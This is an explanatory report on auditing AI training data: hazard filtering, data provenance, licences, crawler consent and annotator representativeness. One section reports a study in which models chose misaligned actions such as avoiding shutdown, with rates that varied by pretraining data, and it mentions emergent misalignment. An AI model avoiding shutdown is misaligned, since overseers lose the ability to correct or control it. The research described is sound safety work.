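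The researchers measured relevance in two steps. A language model extracted a blocklist of 6,178 terms from 15,231 scientific papers on hazardous subjects. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms. The weaker filter sent those documents to a classifier, which could reinstate them. In their main comparison, the researchers used the weaker filter only in the last stage of training, on a smaller collection with more scientific text. They also trained models with it from the start and got similar results.

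The blocklist caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents in a test set, but only 44 percent of what it flagged was hazardous. It contained ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so a harmless page about vaccination could easily be removed. The share of text flagged as hazardous also depended on where the researchers set the threshold, so an auditor's report of that share means little without the threshold. In the last stage of training, the blocklist alone removed 9.36 percent of documents, the blocklist with a cautious classifier removed 4.96 percent, and the blocklist with a more permissive classifier removed 2.02 percent.

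The models then answered questions from WMDP-Bio, which tests knowledge that is related to biological weapons but less dangerous in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the models rated each option without seeing the others.

| Training data | Hazard test, options shown | Hazard test, options rated separately | Average of four general tests |
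|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strong filter, then weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

In the second version of the test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and they lost little or no general ability. The effect also lasted when the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards, which matters for a model that anyone can download and retrain. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1 percent.

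However, the filtered models still did well on questions about hazardous knowledge when given a passage containing the answer, so filtering offers little protection if a model can search the web. The researchers tested only one size of model, did not train it to follow instructions, and relied on multiple-choice questions. They also used an existing benchmark to define hazardous knowledge and acknowledged that they had not addressed where to draw the line. The experiment therefore supports filtering as a way to meet a specification, but it does not show that this specification is the right one.

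O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well for behaviour as for knowledge. Other researchers had removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts, found in few documents, to help with a weapon, but can be rude without special knowledge. It may even need examples of rudeness to learn what to avoid. If they are right, toxic text could be relevant to the purpose of preventing toxicity.

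### Text about AI

Pretraining data contain many stories, news reports and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to act that way. They compared four models of the same size as those in the biology experiment. One was trained on ordinary data. For the second, a blocklist removed most text about AI, 9.30 percent of the main pretraining data. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems facing high-stakes decisions behaved either badly or well.

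The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two actions to choose from, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. A language model had written the scenarios, basing some on articles about AI safety and others on textbooks. The invented documents covered the situations in the article-based scenarios but not those in the textbook-based ones. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

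| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45 to 9 percent is weaker evidence than the fall from 40 to 6 percent, because the model was trained on an average of 2,815 documents about each of the situations behind the first result, all showing the right choice. Adding good examples helped far more than removing text about AI, but the removal also helped, which suggests that filtering can affect behaviour as well as knowledge.

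All four models then went through the same fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary data still chose the misaligned action on 34 percent of article questions, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Along with this benefit, average scores on general tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Two of the results make relevance harder to judge from the documents alone. After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary data, even though it had started out worse. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct later, but they have no firm explanation. Timing also mattered. Adding documents about aligned AI only in the last 1 percent of pretraining reduced the rate of misaligned choices after fine-tuning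 to 15.2 percent, close to the 13.2 percent achieved by adding about ten times as many throughout. An auditor who has the documents but not their training order could misjudge their effect.

Tice and colleagues did not show that such a model would behave well on real tasks. Picking the better of two described actions is much easier than avoiding misbehavior throughout a long task. They trained each model only once, so some smaller differences may be chance, and the models were far weaker than leading ones. Their fine-tuning data mostly targeted misuse by people, so fine-tuning aimed at deception might have closed the gap. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that none of the four data mixtures prevented emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave more widely. *Alignment midtraining for animals*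 (2026) has since extended the approach to a single value, compassion for animals.

### Is human behaviour the right target?

In both experiments, the researchers decided in advance what the model should do. Developers who use preference data often leave that decision to the annotators, and Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue that this is usually a mistake. They describe alignment as changing a model's parameters θ with respect to the distance ‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖, where ω is the target and f and g put the model and the target on a common scale. Alignment is empirical if ω is observed human behaviour, and prescriptive if ω follows from rules stated beforehand. They object mainly to empirical alignment before a model's release, because it builds any bias in the observations into the model, where it is hard to separate from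 everything else.

Part of the argument comes from survey research. Most survey errors do not shrink as the sample grows. Suppose people are evenly split between a cautious answer and a bold one, but the cautious answer always appears first, which raises its share of votes to 55 percent. Increasing the sample from 1,000 votes to 100,000 narrows the margin of error from 3 points to 0.3, but the result stays at 55 percent, so the developer becomes more confident in a wrong figure. The makeup of the annotator pool can introduce a similar bias.

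People's preferences may also change as they use AI, so a model's earlier answers can shape the judgements that train its successor. People also often contradict themselves, as when an annotator prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Developers commonly train a second model to give each answer a score, but no scores can satisfy A > B > C > A. Rodemann and colleagues note that most people agree their preferences should be consistent even when they aren't, so a model that imitates their choices copies mistakes they would like to avoid. The researchers suggest asking about A and B, then B and C, and inferring the preference between A and C where possible. This guarantees consistency, but if the first answer was a slip, the error carries into what is inferred from it, and no later question can expose it.

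Newer evidence supports their concern about the data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often respond without having a real opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

Rodemann and colleagues support their own proposal with a weaker experiment. They compared two ways of choosing each next word from the same model. One produced text statistically closer to human writing, while the other scored better on a fixed formula for coherence and variety. Human evaluators found the second more coherent in 66 percent of comparisons. The result is a good argument against imitating how people write, but it does little to show that developers should stop asking people what they prefer, because human judgement decided which method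 was better.

The case for using observed preferences is also strong. Rodemann and colleagues concede that the method can improve performance, as it did for InstructGPT, and can suit a specific group and application. Developers can also correct preference data once they know what is wrong with them. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the LMArena examples in which voters had voted against refusals, safety on a standard test rose by 37 percent with no loss of general performance. The researchers combined the two approaches by keeping most of the votes and overruling those that conflicted with a rule.

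The objection's weight depends on the purpose. Popular preferences hardly matter when the purpose is to remove hazardous knowledge. If a model is meant to follow written principles, those principles are the target, and annotators' choices are only evidence of how people apply them. A model that should reflect a public's values needs observations of that public, because nobody can deduce from axioms what people in Denmark think about euthanasia. The developer must still say which observations count. PRISM's participants stated their preferences in a survey and then talked to several models, and the preferences they showed in conversation differed from the ones they had stated.

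## Tracing where the data came from

Once the purpose is clear, the auditor can start examining the data by asking where they came from. A statistical office can usually answer quickly. If it calculates business turnover from tax returns, it knows which authority sent the file, when and under which law, and it can list everything its own programs have done to the file since.

### How statistical offices keep track

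Offices know these things because they keep records at every stage. UNECE's Generic Statistical Business Process Model describes the phases of production and the work that continues through all of them. Metadata management means recording definitions and sources as early as possible and passing them on with the data from phase to phase. Process data are by-products of the work, such as program logs or the time spent on an interview. Data supplier management covers contact with data providers, for example to ask about an unexpected change.

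Suppose the tax authority raises the turnover threshold above which firms must file a return, and the number of firms in its data falls from 200,000 to 170,000. Unless the statistical office has recorded the new threshold, 15 percent of firms would appear to have closed.

The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV model is a general way to record such histories. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (2026) explains that the model represents them as entities, activities and agents. In the tax example, the original and cleaned files are entities, removing duplicates is an activity, and the statistician who ran the program is an agent.

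In a standard on data quality for machine learning, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) distinguish the data originator, who created the data, from the data holder, who has legal control over their use. On the pharmacists' forum, the originator of a post is the pharmacist who wrote it, and the holder may be the company that runs the site. Both can have rights, so an auditor has to ask about both.

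### What the record must hold

An auditor needs at least the following facts about each document. The entries describe an imaginary post on the pharmacists' forum.

| Fact | Entry for the post |
|---|---|
| Original source | Address of the discussion, and the author's username |
| Dates | Written in March 2014, collected in June 2021 |
| Licence | None: the author keeps the copyright |
| Consent | The site allowed crawlers in 2021 but has blocked them since 2024 |
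| Filters | Name, version and threshold of each filter, and the post's score |
| Translation or rewriting | None (otherwise the original text and the tool) |
| Synthetic generation | None (otherwise the model, its version and the prompt) |
| Version | The release of the corpus that contains this copy |

*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) adds the person who decided what to include, and the date of that decision.

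Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the best-known template for this information, the datasheet for datasets. In it, a dataset's creators explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what people should use it for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. But a datasheet describes a whole dataset, so it can explain a filter without showing what the filter did to an individual post. People also have to write and read each datasheet themselves, which becomes impractical when a model learns from hundreds of datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed a Data Provenance Card, which software compiles from structured records. Developers can search these cards and join them when they combine datasets.

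### From a forum post to a training batch

The Allen Institute for AI published the training data of its model OLMo 2, so outsiders can trace a document through most of the process. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the main steps.

Common Crawl fetches the web page containing the pharmacist's post and stores it with its address and the crawl date. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which website owners can list pages that crawlers should leave alone. But the forum's terms of use are on another page, so the stored copy may contain nothing about permission. Software then converts the page to plain text, often removing the username and the post's date along with the menus and adverts. If the post's date is lost, advice from 2014 looks as recent as the crawl.

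Next, the developers use simple rules to remove poor pages and delete duplicates. If another site had copied the discussion, they may keep the copy instead of the original, and the recorded source will then be a site that had no right to the text. A classifier scores the remaining pages, and the developers keep only the top 10 percent. Anyone who later receives the corpus without the scores and the rejected pages cannot tell why this post was kept and a similar one was not.

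OLMo 2's developers mixed the surviving web pages with text from six other sources, including academic papers, code and Wikipedia. They trained their largest model on one and a half passes through the mix, so the post would have been used once or twice. The corpus has its own licence, which people can easily mistake for a licence to the post. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) points out that ODC-By, a common licence for large web corpora, does not extend to the individual documents. If the developer later corrects the corpus but keeps the same name, nobody can tell which version a model was trained on.

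Rewriting probably makes data the hardest to trace. If a developer has a language model translate the post or turn it into a question and answer, the result may not share a single sentence with the original. It will also reflect whatever that model learned from its own training data, which may be secret. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, describes this as a second layer of unknown sources. Ordinary web crawls have the same problem because AI models write a growing share of the web.

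### Licences

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and legal experts, published the first large audit of dataset licences in 2023. It covered 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 widely used collections. For each dataset, annotators looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code. The group compared the results with the labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three websites where developers find datasets. These sites listed no licence for about 70 percent of the datasets. After the annotators' search, 31 percent still had no known licence.

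Wrong labels are worse than missing ones, because they give a developer no reason to look further. The annotators found 432 datasets whose licences allowed only non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face listed no licence for 217 of these and a licence permitting commercial use for another 122, so it showed a restriction on only 93, or 22 percent. The true number of restricted datasets may be lower, though, because the researchers counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. Those terms forbid using the company's models to develop competing ones, and it is unclear whether they bind people who did not generate the text themselves.

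Newer audits have found similar problems. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 1,015 datasets with permissive licence labels such as MIT. These licences let anyone reuse the data, provided they keep the licence text and the copyright notice. The licence text was missing from 96.5 percent of the datasets, and only 2.3 percent had both the text and the notice. The researchers consider this a serious legal risk. But someone who picks the MIT label probably wants to allow reuse, so the missing files may be better evidence of poor record-keeping than of a lack of permission.

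*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, traces how licences change as others build on a dataset. It covers 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. In 62.3 percent of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. For example, 1,656 applications use the model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has a permissive licence. Of its 21 listed training datasets, nine have no licence and three have share-alike licences, which require any adaptation to keep the same terms.

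Among chains where all three links had a licence, 15,678 began with a share-alike dataset, but only 739 of these (4.7 percent) ended with a share-alike application. The other developers did not necessarily break the terms, since that may depend on whether the law treats a model as an adaptation of its training data. But anyone who reads only the application's licence in those cases will miss the dataset's share-alike condition.

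A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5 percent of the cases in which a model with a definite licence drew on an unlicensed dataset, so an auditor could catch many of these cases by checking a few popular datasets. However, the audit could cover only models that declare their training datasets, and just 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face do.

A licence label can also be worthless because of where the data came from. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label that the rightholders had never agreed to. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a US federal judge ruled that fair use covered Anthropic's training on books but not obtaining and storing pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The source of data can therefore matter legally even when training on it requires no licence, which is a good reason to record source and licence separately.

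### Consent and its withdrawal

Most web pages have no open licence, so researchers also look at whether their owners have objected. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024), the Data Provenance Initiative's second audit, covered about 14,000 websites behind the web corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 were the largest sources of text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample of sites that all three corpora had used. The researchers consulted archived copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024.

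In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the text came from sites that completely blocked at least one crawler on a list of AI developers and web archives. By April 2024, the share was between 5 and 7 percent, depending on the corpus. Among the largest sources, the share rose within a year from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent. Terms of service restricted the use of even more of the text, 45 percent in C4, although most crawlers ignore them.

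These figures do not show that anyone ignored an objection, because C4 consists of pages from April 2019, long before most of the blocks appeared. A record with only the current robots.txt would wrongly suggest that the developer had ignored it, while one with only the 2019 version would omit the owners' later objections. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes the same gap in CommonPool, a collection of images and captions from Common Crawl. It reports 353,000 robots.txt files that mentioned Common Crawl's crawler, and suggests that the owners added these lines after the crawl.

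Blocking has since become fairly common on the sites researchers usually study. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5 percent of the websites it studied blocked Common Crawl, while 4.0 percent blocked Google's search crawler.

Opting out of AI training is much rarer on ordinary websites, and the owner may not have made the choice. In October 2026, EU law allowed anyone to mine text they could lawfully access unless the rightholder had opted out in a machine-readable way. That month, for *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites to see who had set their opt-outs. The share of sites opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. A default setting on one online-shop platform, Shoptet, produced 78 percent of the Czech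 opt-outs. Where owners had to switch the opt-out on themselves, at most 2.1 percent of a provider's sites had it.

Most owners evidently keep the default setting, so neither an opt-out nor its absence is strong evidence of what they want. Whether a default counts as the rightholder's decision is an open legal question. Lawenda also found that lists of websites based on Common Crawl understate refusals, because sites that block Common Crawl's crawler rarely appear on them. In a random sample from the official register of Slovak domains, 4.30 percent opted out, compared with 2.94 percent on the Common Crawl list.

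Even a deliberate opt-out can block more than the owner intends. More than a third of crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes, according to *terms.txt* (2026), so an owner who blocks training may also disappear from search results. The same article notes that Perplexity, an AI search company, fetched pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawler. An auditor should therefore record the date of each signal, the crawler it applies to and, if possible, who set it. Consent is easier to document for preference data, because a developer can keep a signed agreement with every annotator.

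### Open and closed corpora

How much of this an auditor can check depends largely on whether the developer publishes the data. In 2025, for example, Kandpal and colleagues published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under open licences. They left out sources if they were not confident that the rightholder had supplied the licence.

The researchers searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for web pages with signs of a Creative Commons licence. Such a sign might apply only to one picture on a page, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand. They also excluded text written by language models, because it is unclear what licence such text can have. However, they used speech-recognition software to transcribe 1.1 million YouTube videos, so some of the words still came from a model, and a good record would mention that. They acknowledge that some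 wrongly licensed text has probably slipped through.

Two models trained on this corpus performed about as well as early Llama models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. All of these models are small by current standards, so it remains unclear whether openly licensed text is enough to train a leading model.

For a closed corpus, an outside auditor may have only the developer's description of the data. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but an auditor cannot use it to trace an individual post. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that the share going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. The share would fall if developers became more secretive, but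 also if users moved to models whose data had always been closed.

A developer who can't publish the text could still publish its history. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) suggests releasing processing logs, summary statistics and hashes for patient records. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. An auditor who later gets access to the file can use the hash to confirm that it is the one in the log, but not that the log was accurate.

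### From a model's answer back to its sources

When records are missing, an auditor who has the full training data can search it for the words in the model's answers. The model's parameters are little help in tracing an answer to its source, because they contain no links to the text that shaped them.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds every stretch of an OLMo model's answer that appears word for word in the model's training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. This takes only seconds because the researchers indexed the text in alphabetical order.

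Many matches are ordinary phrases, so the software keeps only the least likely ones. It estimates a phrase's likelihood by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. If three tokens make up 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 of all tokens, the estimate is one in a billion. The software keeps one phrase for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase, often with the address of the original web page.

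A match shows that the wording was in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as the cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is right. Matches can also be very literal. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a short biography of the singer Celine Dion produces five matches, one of which stops in the middle of a song title.

The absence of a match proves even less. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens but much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15, because each new name interrupted the match. Likewise, if a model learned a dose from the pharmacist's post and stated it in different words, the search could easily miss the post.

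Other methods estimate how strongly each training example influenced an answer. *DebugLM* (2026) describes them as computationally intensive and approximate, with unstable results when training has several stages, as it does for chatbots. It proposes training a model to identify its own sources, which a developer would have to plan in advance.

An auditor also can't count on finding out which model wrote a synthetic dataset. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) showed that further fine-tuning can make an earlier source impossible to recover with the methods tested. Failing to detect a source is therefore no evidence that the developer didn't use it. The developer has to record the model's name when generating the data.

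### What a complete record leaves open

Suppose an auditor draws 200 posts from the pharmacists' forum and finds a complete record for each, including the author, the date, the permission and every processing step. An expert then reads the posts and finds wrong doses in 12 and an admission of ignorance in only 3. Despite the complete records, 6 percent of the sampled posts are wrong, and the collection is nearly useless for teaching a model to admit what it doesn't know.

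Strict rules about permission can make the content worse for some purposes. The Common Pile includes many books published before 1929 because their US copyright has expired. A medical handbook from 1925 would pass every check of origin and licence, yet its advice on doses could be dangerous today. The auditor could at least see from the record how old the book is. If an expert found errors in the book, the auditor could also use the record to trace other documents that came from the same source or went through the same faulty program.

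## Checking who and what the data cover

An auditor can trace every post on a pharmacists' forum to its author and still overlook everyone who never posted there. In the total survey error framework, leaving these people out is an error of representation, which is distinct from errors of measurement such as wrong labels.

### How surveys lose people

A survey starts with a target population, such as all adults in a country. Researchers seldom have a complete list of its members, so they use a sampling frame, such as a register of addresses. They invite some of the people in the frame, and some of those people answer.

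In their paper on *balance*, Meta's survey-weighting software, Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) describe the error that can arise at each step of a survey. Coverage error occurs when the frame doesn't match the population. Sampling error occurs because the people invited differ by chance from the rest of the frame. Non-response error occurs when those who answer differ from those who don't. The usual margin of error includes only sampling error.

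In 1936, the American magazine Literary Digest sent a presidential election poll to 10 million people and received about 2.4 million replies. It predicted a decisive victory for Alfred Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won 62 percent of the vote. The magazine had taken names from lists of its readers, phone owners and club members, so it missed many poorer voters. The poll is a standard example of coverage error, although research suggests that non-response contributed more to the wrong prediction, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to reply. Comparing the mailing list with the electorate would not have revealed this difference in willingness.

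The table applies the same steps to training data.

| Step | Survey | Annotators | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | All adults in a country | The public whose values the model should reflect | No agreed population |
| Frame | A register of addresses | People registered with a labelling company | Pages that a crawler can find |
| Selection | A random draw | The company's invitations and entry tests | The crawl schedule and the developer's filters |
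| Non-response | People who ignore the invitation | People who decline the task or quit | Sites that block the crawler |

### Who the annotators are

If a model is supposed to reflect the values of American adults, they are the target population, and the auditor can use official statistics to look up how they are distributed by age, education and region. The annotators may differ from this population at every stage of recruitment. People who register with a labelling company probably have spare time and need the money, and the company may then invite only those who did well on earlier tasks.

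These differences do harm only if the missing people would have answered differently. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* that age, education and cultural background influence how people label text. But a shortage of left-handed annotators would hardly change whether an answer is labeled rude. To judge a pool of annotators, an auditor has to know how taking part is related to the answers people give.

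### A small correlation and a large sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expresses this relationship as a single number. For any sample, the following equation holds exactly:

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the population size, n is the sample size, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, which is larger when people's answers differ more. The data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the data (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the answer. If people who like cautious answers are more likely to become annotators, ρ is positive and the data overstate support for caution.

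Suppose five people in a population of ten prefer a cautious answer. Four of the ten become annotators, and three of those four prefer the cautious answer. The sample mean is 0.75 and the population mean is 0.5, so the error is 0.25. Across the ten people, the correlation between being an annotator and preferring the cautious answer is ρ = 0.41, and 0.41 × √(6/4) × 0.5 is also 0.25.

The equation follows from algebra alone, with no assumption about how people entered the sample, but the recorded answers must be correct. The error equals the covariance between taking part and the answer, divided by the share of people who take part, f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of taking part is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this by f gives √((1 − f)/f), or √((N − n)/n).

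Suppose that 100,000 volunteers from a population of 250 million adults rate a model's answers, and that ρ is 0.005. The middle term is √(249,900,000/100,000), or about 50, so the error is 0.25 standard deviations. A random sample of n people typically has an error of σ/√n, which equals 0.25σ when n is 16. The estimate from the 100,000 volunteers is therefore about as accurate as one from a random sample of 16 people.

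If the public is evenly split between two answers, σ is 0.5 and the volunteers favour one answer by 62.5 percent to 37.5. The usual margin of error would be only 0.3 percentage points. The correlation behind this error is small, at 0.005, and means here that 1 in 2,000 people on one side volunteered, compared with 1 in 3,333 on the other. A difference like that would not be surprising on a website where anyone can vote.

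Random sampling avoids the problem by keeping ρ close to 1/√N, which is about 0.00006 for a population of 250 million. Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016, so his supporters were slightly less likely to appear in the data. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, 1 percent of eligible voters, give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

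Anyone who knows the true population mean can solve the equation for ρ. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* that a self-selected sample alone is not enough to determine ρ. For preference data, the population mean is usually unknown, because no office records how people want a chatbot to answer.

A developer could put some of the same questions to a small random sample of the public and use the result as the benchmark. A cheaper check is to ask the annotators a question that official statistics already cover, such as whether they voted, and compare their answers with the official figure. A large gap would show that the pool is unrepresentative, but a small one would prove little, since annotators could vote at the same rate as the public and still differ from it on how cautious medical advice should be.

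### The dispute over vaccine surveys

Statisticians can rarely calculate ρ for large surveys, but they could for surveys of COVID-19 vaccination because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of adults with these counts.

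| Survey | Responses | Source of respondents | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 a wave | Households whose email address or mobile number the Census Bureau had | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited from postal addresses, with tablets and internet access for members who had none | 4.2 points |

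Ignoring the survey's weights, the Facebook survey's 17-point error implies a ρ of roughly 0.011 (0.17 ÷ (31.6 × 0.49)). Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April its 250,000 weekly responses were equivalent to a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The smallest survey's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. However, small size alone doesn't protect a survey from error, since two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys they examined also missed the official figure.

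Weighting explains only part of the difference. The Facebook survey did not adjust for education or race, but Household Pulse adjusted for both and was still wrong by more than ten points in late May. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave by age and gender only, as the Facebook survey did, the Axios-Ipsos estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. Most of Axios-Ipsos's advantage probably came from how it recruited people.

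Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the Facebook survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* that it overestimated vaccination but object to judging it on that figure. They had designed it to detect sudden local rises in symptoms, which requires many responses from each area. It could also rank the states by vaccination rate. On 27 March, nearly its worst date for this task, a random sample would have needed almost 4,000 people to rank the states as accurately, and by summer it would have needed 15,000 to 20,000.

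Reinhart and Tibshirani also argue that ρ is a poor measure of a survey's quality, because it can rise when nothing about the survey has changed. Their example has two groups of equal size. People in the hesitant group are half as likely to be vaccinated as people in the keen group, and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. When 20 percent of the keen group are vaccinated, the true rate for the population is 15 percent and the survey's estimate is 18 percent. When that share rises to 80 percent, the true rate is 60 percent and the estimate is 72 percent. The error has grown from 3 percentage points to 12, although nobody has become less willing to answer.

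Bradley and colleagues warned against using such surveys even for trends, and the same example gives some support to that warning. The true rate rises by 45 points while the survey shows a rise of 54, so the survey correctly shows an increase but overstates its speed. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys overestimated how fast vaccination was rising.

The other objection is that the calculation assumes truthful answers. Suppose half the population is vaccinated, and an intimidating interviewer gets everyone in a perfectly random sample to say they are. The error is 50 percentage points, and solving the equation gives a large ρ even though the selection was sound. A ρ calculated from a benchmark therefore includes every kind of error, so an auditor can't tell from it whether to fix the recruitment or the questions.

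Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) later tested both sides' claims on the Facebook survey in India and the United States, in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. In India, the survey's median error for the level of vaccination was 39 percentage points. A typical week's responses were as informative as a random sample of 2 people for the level, and of 1,922 for the change from one week to the next. In the United States, the equivalent sample sizes were 15 for the level and 10,113 for the change. The survey was therefore nearly useless for levels but quite good for short-term changes, though even 10,113 was only about 4 percent of the responses collected.

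A pool of annotators could likewise suit one use and not another. Volunteers might reliably show that people like this month's model better than last month's, provided the mix of volunteers stays the same, but they would be a poor basis for estimating what share of the public wants a model to refuse questions about drug doses. Preference training depends on such shares, because the model that scores answers learns from how often annotators chose each one.

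### Weighting annotators to match a public

Eckman and colleagues tried survey weighting on annotators, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the population divided by its share of the annotator pool.

The researchers started with 3,000 tweets that many people had already labelled as offensive or not. From these labels, they simulated two equally large groups of annotators, one quick to see offence and one slow. A balanced pool had six annotators from each group for every tweet, while an unbalanced pool had six slow annotators and three quick ones. In the unbalanced pool, the slow group's weight was therefore 0.75 (0.5 ÷ 0.667) and the quick group's was 1.5 (0.5 ÷ 0.333). Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so they could count each label from the quick group twice.

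They then trained a small language model on each set of labels. For each model, they measured the average gap between the probability it gave that a tweet was offensive and the share of annotators who had called it offensive. With an unbalanced pool, the gap grew as the two groups disagreed more. With the duplicated labels, the gap stayed close to the balanced pool's.

The models' scores on a yes-or-no test hardly differed between the pools, so an auditor who checked only those scores would have missed the bias. Hate speech was much rarer in the data, and the correction made little difference there except on tweets the original annotators had disagreed about.

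The correction would be harder in practice than in the simulation, where group membership was the only cause of disagreement and the researchers knew each annotator's group. A developer has to find out which characteristics affect the answers, collect them from annotators (who don't always tell the truth), and find reliable population figures for the same characteristics. Weighting by characteristics unrelated to the answers does not reduce the bias.

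Weighting can also make estimates less precise. Suppose a group makes up half the population but only 5 of 100 annotators. Each of those 5 gets a weight of 10, and by the standard formula the 100 annotators provide only as much information as 19 equally weighted ones. If the group is missing altogether, weighting can't correct for its absence. As Sarig and colleagues note, a survey conducted only in the United States can't be adjusted to represent Canadians.

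In the conference talk *High Quality Training Data for AI Models*, Eckman (2025) listed which population to weight the data to as an open question. A chatbot may have users in a hundred countries, and its answers may affect people who never use it, so the developer has to settle this in the alignment purpose.

### Web text has no agreed population

Choosing a population is even harder for pretraining data, because a corpus could be meant to represent every public web page, everything people have written, everyone who speaks a language, or every question users will ask. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) compares this to the problem of sampling frames in surveys, and says that web text tends to reflect the views of English-speaking, educated and affluent people.

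Even the share of English on the web is uncertain. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, 49.5 percent of websites were in English in August 2026. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, estimates that about 20 percent of web pages are in English and 19 percent in Chinese. The first source measures sites and the second measures pages, so both figures could be reasonable. A corpus that is 35 percent English would have too little English compared with W3Techs' figure and too much compared with OBDILCI's.

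Common Crawl is the closest thing to a sampling frame, and its October 2026 archive contains 2.16 billion pages. In 2018, its crawler found pages partly by following up to six links from the homepages of the top 60 million hosts and domains, which favours sites that others link to. The number of pages varies from month to month with the available starting addresses, the schedule for revisiting pages, and technical problems. Pages are not drawn at random, so nobody can calculate a page's chance of inclusion.

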